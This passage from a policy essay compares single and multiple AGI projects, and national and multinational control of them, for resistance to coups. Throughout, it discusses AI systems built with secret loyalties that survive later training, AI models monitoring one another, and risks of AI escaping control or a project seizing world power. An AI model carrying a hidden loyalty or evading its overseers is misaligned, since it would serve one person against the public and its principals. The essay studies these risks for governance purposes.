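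Partners could get more protection without provoking more political opposition by concentrating on rules that would barely inconvenience an honest host. Access to usage logs, a ban on AI systems loyal to individuals and a minimum number of human researchers would be fairly light burdens, although the staffing minimum would become a heavier one once AI can do the research faster. These rules would mostly help partners notice a coup plot. Stopping one may require an off-switch that also covers the host's military systems, and even a president with no wish to seize power would have good reasons to refuse that.

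## One shared project or several separate ones

Even if the host government kept every promise, a shared project could still make it easier to seize power, because most plans for such a project also remove its rivals. The MAGIC proposal of 2023 would let only one facility in the world develop advanced AI. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Belfield proposes an allied partnership that would first run alongside the private companies and absorb them only if it went well. Belfield accepts that absorbing them would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

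### Counting projects and counting governments

"Centralisation" can refer to two different numbers: how many projects are building AGI, and how many governments have authority over each of them.

| | One government has authority over each project | Several governments have authority over each project |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A national project, such as the fictional Project Prometheus | MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" |
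| Several projects | The leading American AI companies in 2026 | Several AI companies in which many governments own voting shares |

MacAskill compares the two arrangements in the top row and argues that coalitions are safer than single democracies. This seems right if the partners have real powers. A national project could have domestic checks, such as the board with binding authority that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends, but it would still answer to one government.

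Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's argument against a single Western project mostly compares the two arrangements in the left-hand column. Both arguments can be correct. But the United States in 2026 has several leading AI companies under one government, so a shared monopoly would add governments that can object to a plot and remove developers that can check one another's work.

It also matters whether separate projects answer to the same government. Competition between American companies is good protection against a coup by the head of any one of them, because the others could expose or resist the plot. It is much weaker protection against a coup by the president, who has legal power over all of them.

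### Why a single project concentrates power

In work published with Forethought in December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson argue that a project without rivals would have more resources than any one company has now, and that few outsiders would have both the expertise to expose its misconduct and a reason to do so. The rest of society would also have worse AI, because a monopoly has less reason to release better products quickly, sell them widely or keep prices low. The project would probably also grow closer to the US government, because the president cannot work closely with every company but could easily do so with one project.

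Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of a single project matters more than the number of projects.

Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to coups in April 2025 and gave three reasons for concern:

- **Secret loyalties would be harder to detect.** Nobody outside the project would understand the techniques for creating and finding them as well as the project did. Several projects of similar ability could also have their AI systems monitor each other in important settings, which a single project with a large lead makes impossible.
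- **Exclusive access would be more likely.** Fewer developers would have frontier AI of their own, and the project would lose no customers by keeping its best models to itself.
- **There would be a single point of failure.** The government and the military would depend on one supplier, so one secret loyalty or security flaw could affect all their AI systems.

Having several suppliers protects a military only if the loyal systems would stop the disloyal ones. Suppose each supplier's head has a 5% chance of secretly controlling the systems the company sells. With one supplier, the chance that someone secretly controls every system is 5%. With four equal suppliers, the chance that someone controls at least a quarter of the systems is about 19%. Davidson has suggested that a tenth could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, and in that case four suppliers would be worse than one. If the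 other systems would fight back, four suppliers would be far safer, because a plotter would need to control several suppliers' systems.

Separate projects might also be less independent than they look. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading project with strong hacking skills could sabotage its rivals or make their models secretly loyal to itself. They consider this risky for the attacker, but less so if the government supports the attack or nobody can trace it.

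Some people argue that there will eventually be only one project anyway, because frontier AI is becoming too expensive for several. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a frontier model grows about 2.5-fold a year. However, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so poorer developers can often match today's frontier in a year or two. Hadshar and Davidson add that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. They consider a single project plausible but not inevitable.

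### Which of these problems more governments would solve

Partner governments would help most with preventing exclusive access. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a single state has few internal reasons to share its AI, while project members with different strategic interests would find it harder to keep withholding it. The members might still agree to keep the best models among themselves, so a shared project would do more to give access to partner governments than to opposition parties, courts or rival companies in the host country.

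Adding more governments would do less to solve the problem of secret loyalties. They would bring outside auditors, but if the shared project had a monopoly, those auditors would have no independent frontier AI to use. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a member approved to train its own large model would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. That rule is sensible for preventing an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but partners would have to audit the project with either weaker AI or the project's own AI.

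The single point of failure would be worse if all nine founding members bought their military AI from the project, because one secret loyalty could then spread to nine armed forces. Partners might be unable to defend themselves against a usurper in the host country, let alone help anyone there. They could reduce this danger by keeping older or simpler systems from other suppliers for their most important defences.

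### What a monopoly buys

The main argument for a monopoly is that it would let developers slow down. MacAskill ranks at least a short-term monopoly above keeping superintelligence out of any single country's control, in a list he describes as only roughly in order of importance. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. AI systems could by then do much of the safety research, so a month's delay would allow far more research than a month's delay today. A monopoly could also ban especially dangerous uses of AI without losing business to a competitor.

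Less racing could also help to prevent coups. Hadshar and Davidson note that safeguards against them take time and money, which projects in a race may not spend. Letting partner governments approve each new model also takes time, and a month's wait is much easier to accept when no rival will use it to overtake.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case for a unified global project. Developers who say they would like to spend more on safety, but fear that others will overtake them, could then spend more. But the paper also warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single country that signed the agreement.

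A Western monopoly would still have to compete with China. Hadshar and Davidson think that combining Western computing power might widen the American lead and allow a pause later. But China might respond by centralising its own development or trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. Regulation could also reduce racing between Western companies without merging them.

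The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but its models would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to secure than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect that its models would be harder to steal, but that China would put more effort into stealing them.

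MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but concentration of power is one of his main reasons for hesitating to prefer it to well-regulated private development. He says in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibility that software improvements alone would produce only a muted intelligence explosion, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve the problem of keeping AI under control. In either case, the extra time that a monopoly could provide would be less useful.

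Much of this disagreement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. A monopoly that reduced this risk by a fifth would lower it by ten percentage points if it started at 50%, but by only two if it started at 10%. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship equally bad would favour the monopoly only if it raised the risk of dictatorship by less than it lowered the risk of losing control. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why they lean against centralising.

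### People outside the coalition

Forethought claims that the first AGI project could become a world government, which would make the choice of who runs the project much more important. It suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls these examples speculative.

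A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has much more force and could take it over. No higher authority could take over a national project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received a copy of the model weights. Forethought concedes that such threats are somewhat less likely to succeed against a coalition, which would have more military power, perhaps control the whole chip supply chain, and face fewer potential adversaries.

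The same partners that make a project safer for people in the host country could therefore make the project harder for everyone else to resist. MacAskill's nine founding members have about 760 million people, or roughly 9% of the world's population. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion would add only about one more. This may be a fair rough measure of how many moral views the government would include, but it is a poor guide to how safe the other 91% would be. They would have no vote under either one dictator or nine democracies, though they would still have good reason to prefer the democracies.

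Besides their share of equity, MacAskill would offer countries in good standing access to some of the project's AI and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. The sovereignty promises have the same weakness as the host's promises to its partners, and outsiders would have even less power to enforce them because they would have no votes, inspectors or off-switches.

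Excluded countries might also act before the project succeeded. Forethought mentions that they could steal model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack datacentres. A leader in the host country could use such threats as a plausible excuse for emergency powers and secrecy, and frightened partner governments might accept them.

The forum copy, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, concedes in a footnote that putting governments in charge might concentrate power more than leaving AGI to companies, because governments have fewer checks on them. A reader argues in the comments that voters in different democracies could come to behave like one electorate, creating a single point of failure. The reader would prefer a system that could survive many failures at once, especially correlated ones. This risk is a strong argument for keeping some frontier AI outside the coalition's control.

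### A second frontier project

One option is to build another frontier project outside the United States. The Oxford blueprint, which Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025, recommends that "bridge powers" do this together, mainly to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and resources, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

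In October 2025 the United States had nearly fourteen times as much computing power as the other G7 countries combined, which had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The blueprint relies on planned European datacentres, shared data and new research methods to close this gap. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. According to the blueprint, the project would be useful even if it never took the lead.

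Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that reaching the frontier with methods already known to work would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, including about three million advanced chips. That number of chips is 38 times the blueprint's figure for the non-American G7, before allowing for the newer chips being faster. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security.

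A second project would mainly make it harder for the head of an American company or government project to stage a coup, since outsiders would again have AI good enough to audit that person's systems. It would do much less to stop an American president, because the president would still command the army and the foreign project would have no right to intervene. But it might prevent someone who seized power in Washington from taking control of the rest of the world.

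Leicht argues that a project that always stays a few months behind does not solve the problem of dependence, because it could not replace frontier AI when that mattered most. This seems too strong when the goal is preventing coups. A slightly weaker independent model may still help auditors find a secret loyalty, and the project under investigation could not have corrupted it as easily. During a fast intelligence explosion, however, a few months' delay would leave the model too far behind to help.

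The second project would need checks of its own. Leicht wants a small, powerful group of founders to run it like a private AI company. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to pass information between politicians and the project, with no part in the technical work. This arrangement might help the project move quickly, but it would make it hard for governments to notice a plot by one of the founders. Any partner government that also wanted protection against coups would need inspectors as well as a czar.

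A second project would also add another competitor to the race and another set of weights to steal. It would need American chips, which Leicht expects the United States to try to block. He suggests that allies respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips. These are largely the same threats that allies might use to demand a share in an American project, so they may have to choose between using them for that and using them to get chips. Leicht also does not expect governments to commit the money for a second project. Still, MacAskill lists a possible rival allied project among the threats that could bring the United States into a shared one, so preparing for it might be useful even if nobody finished it.

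### Selling shares around the world

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He would rather rely on well-established property law than on an untested international institution. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, and the companies could put some of their datacentres abroad to make a takeover harder.

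This would mainly hinder a head of state trying to take control of AGI. Wealthy domestic and foreign investors would lose money if the government seized the company, so they would have good reason to resist. But the model offers much less protection against the head of the company. In one example, Bostrom describes shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes. These numbers only illustrate how the share classes could work, and Bostrom would like voting power to be widely spread.

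Forethought's main reason for thinking that a company would not become a world government is that a government could step in and take it over. Stronger legal protection against expropriation would therefore also make it harder to stop a chief executive who was preparing a coup. A host could reduce this problem by keeping a narrow emergency power that needed approval from its courts and legislature.

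If several companies used the model, racing would continue much as it does now. Rival countries might feel slightly less need to build their own AGI if they could share the profits, though Bostrom does not expect this to stop them. Using a single company would reduce racing but create another monopoly. The model need not add much security risk, because foreign shareholders would not need access to the weights and the host government could still vet technical staff.

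### Sharing one project's models

A single project could also license its models to many firms. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety testing. Private companies would then adapt its nearly state-of-the-art models and sell access to them.

Licensing would hinder a project director or head of state who wanted sole use of superhuman strategic advice, because companies and political opponents could buy something almost as good. It would do little against a director who had put a secret loyalty into the original model. Davidson and colleagues warn that a loyalty could be designed to survive later training, so dozens of apparently independent products might all serve the same person. They therefore want the military to use AI from several projects, not just from several firms that all rely on the same project.

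A single project that gives firms access to its models would keep most of a monopoly's control over the pace of development. How much this weakens security depends on what the firms receive. If each gets the weights, thieves have more places to steal them from. If the firms only use models running on the project's computers, the weights are safer, but the project can cut off the firms' access.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that, if there are several projects, the leader should have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. At the growth rates Davidson and colleagues give for costs and efficiency, a tenfold lead is worth roughly 14 months of progress. During an intelligence explosion, a project might gain that much in weeks, but the rule would still limit how far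 ahead it could get. But the leader would have less room to slow down safely, and more copies of powerful models would exist.

A less drastic option is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. If several governments shared control of that body, they could slow the race without losing the rival developers who might expose a plot. This looks more promising than a full monopoly as protection against company heads, although a president could still pressure every company in the host country. The body would also need protection, because anyone who captured it could approve one favoured project and hold back the rest.

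*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes much further. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The halt might last for decades. One condition they suggest for ending it is a cautious, globally monitored AI project, whose members would again have to decide how to keep the project from seizing power.
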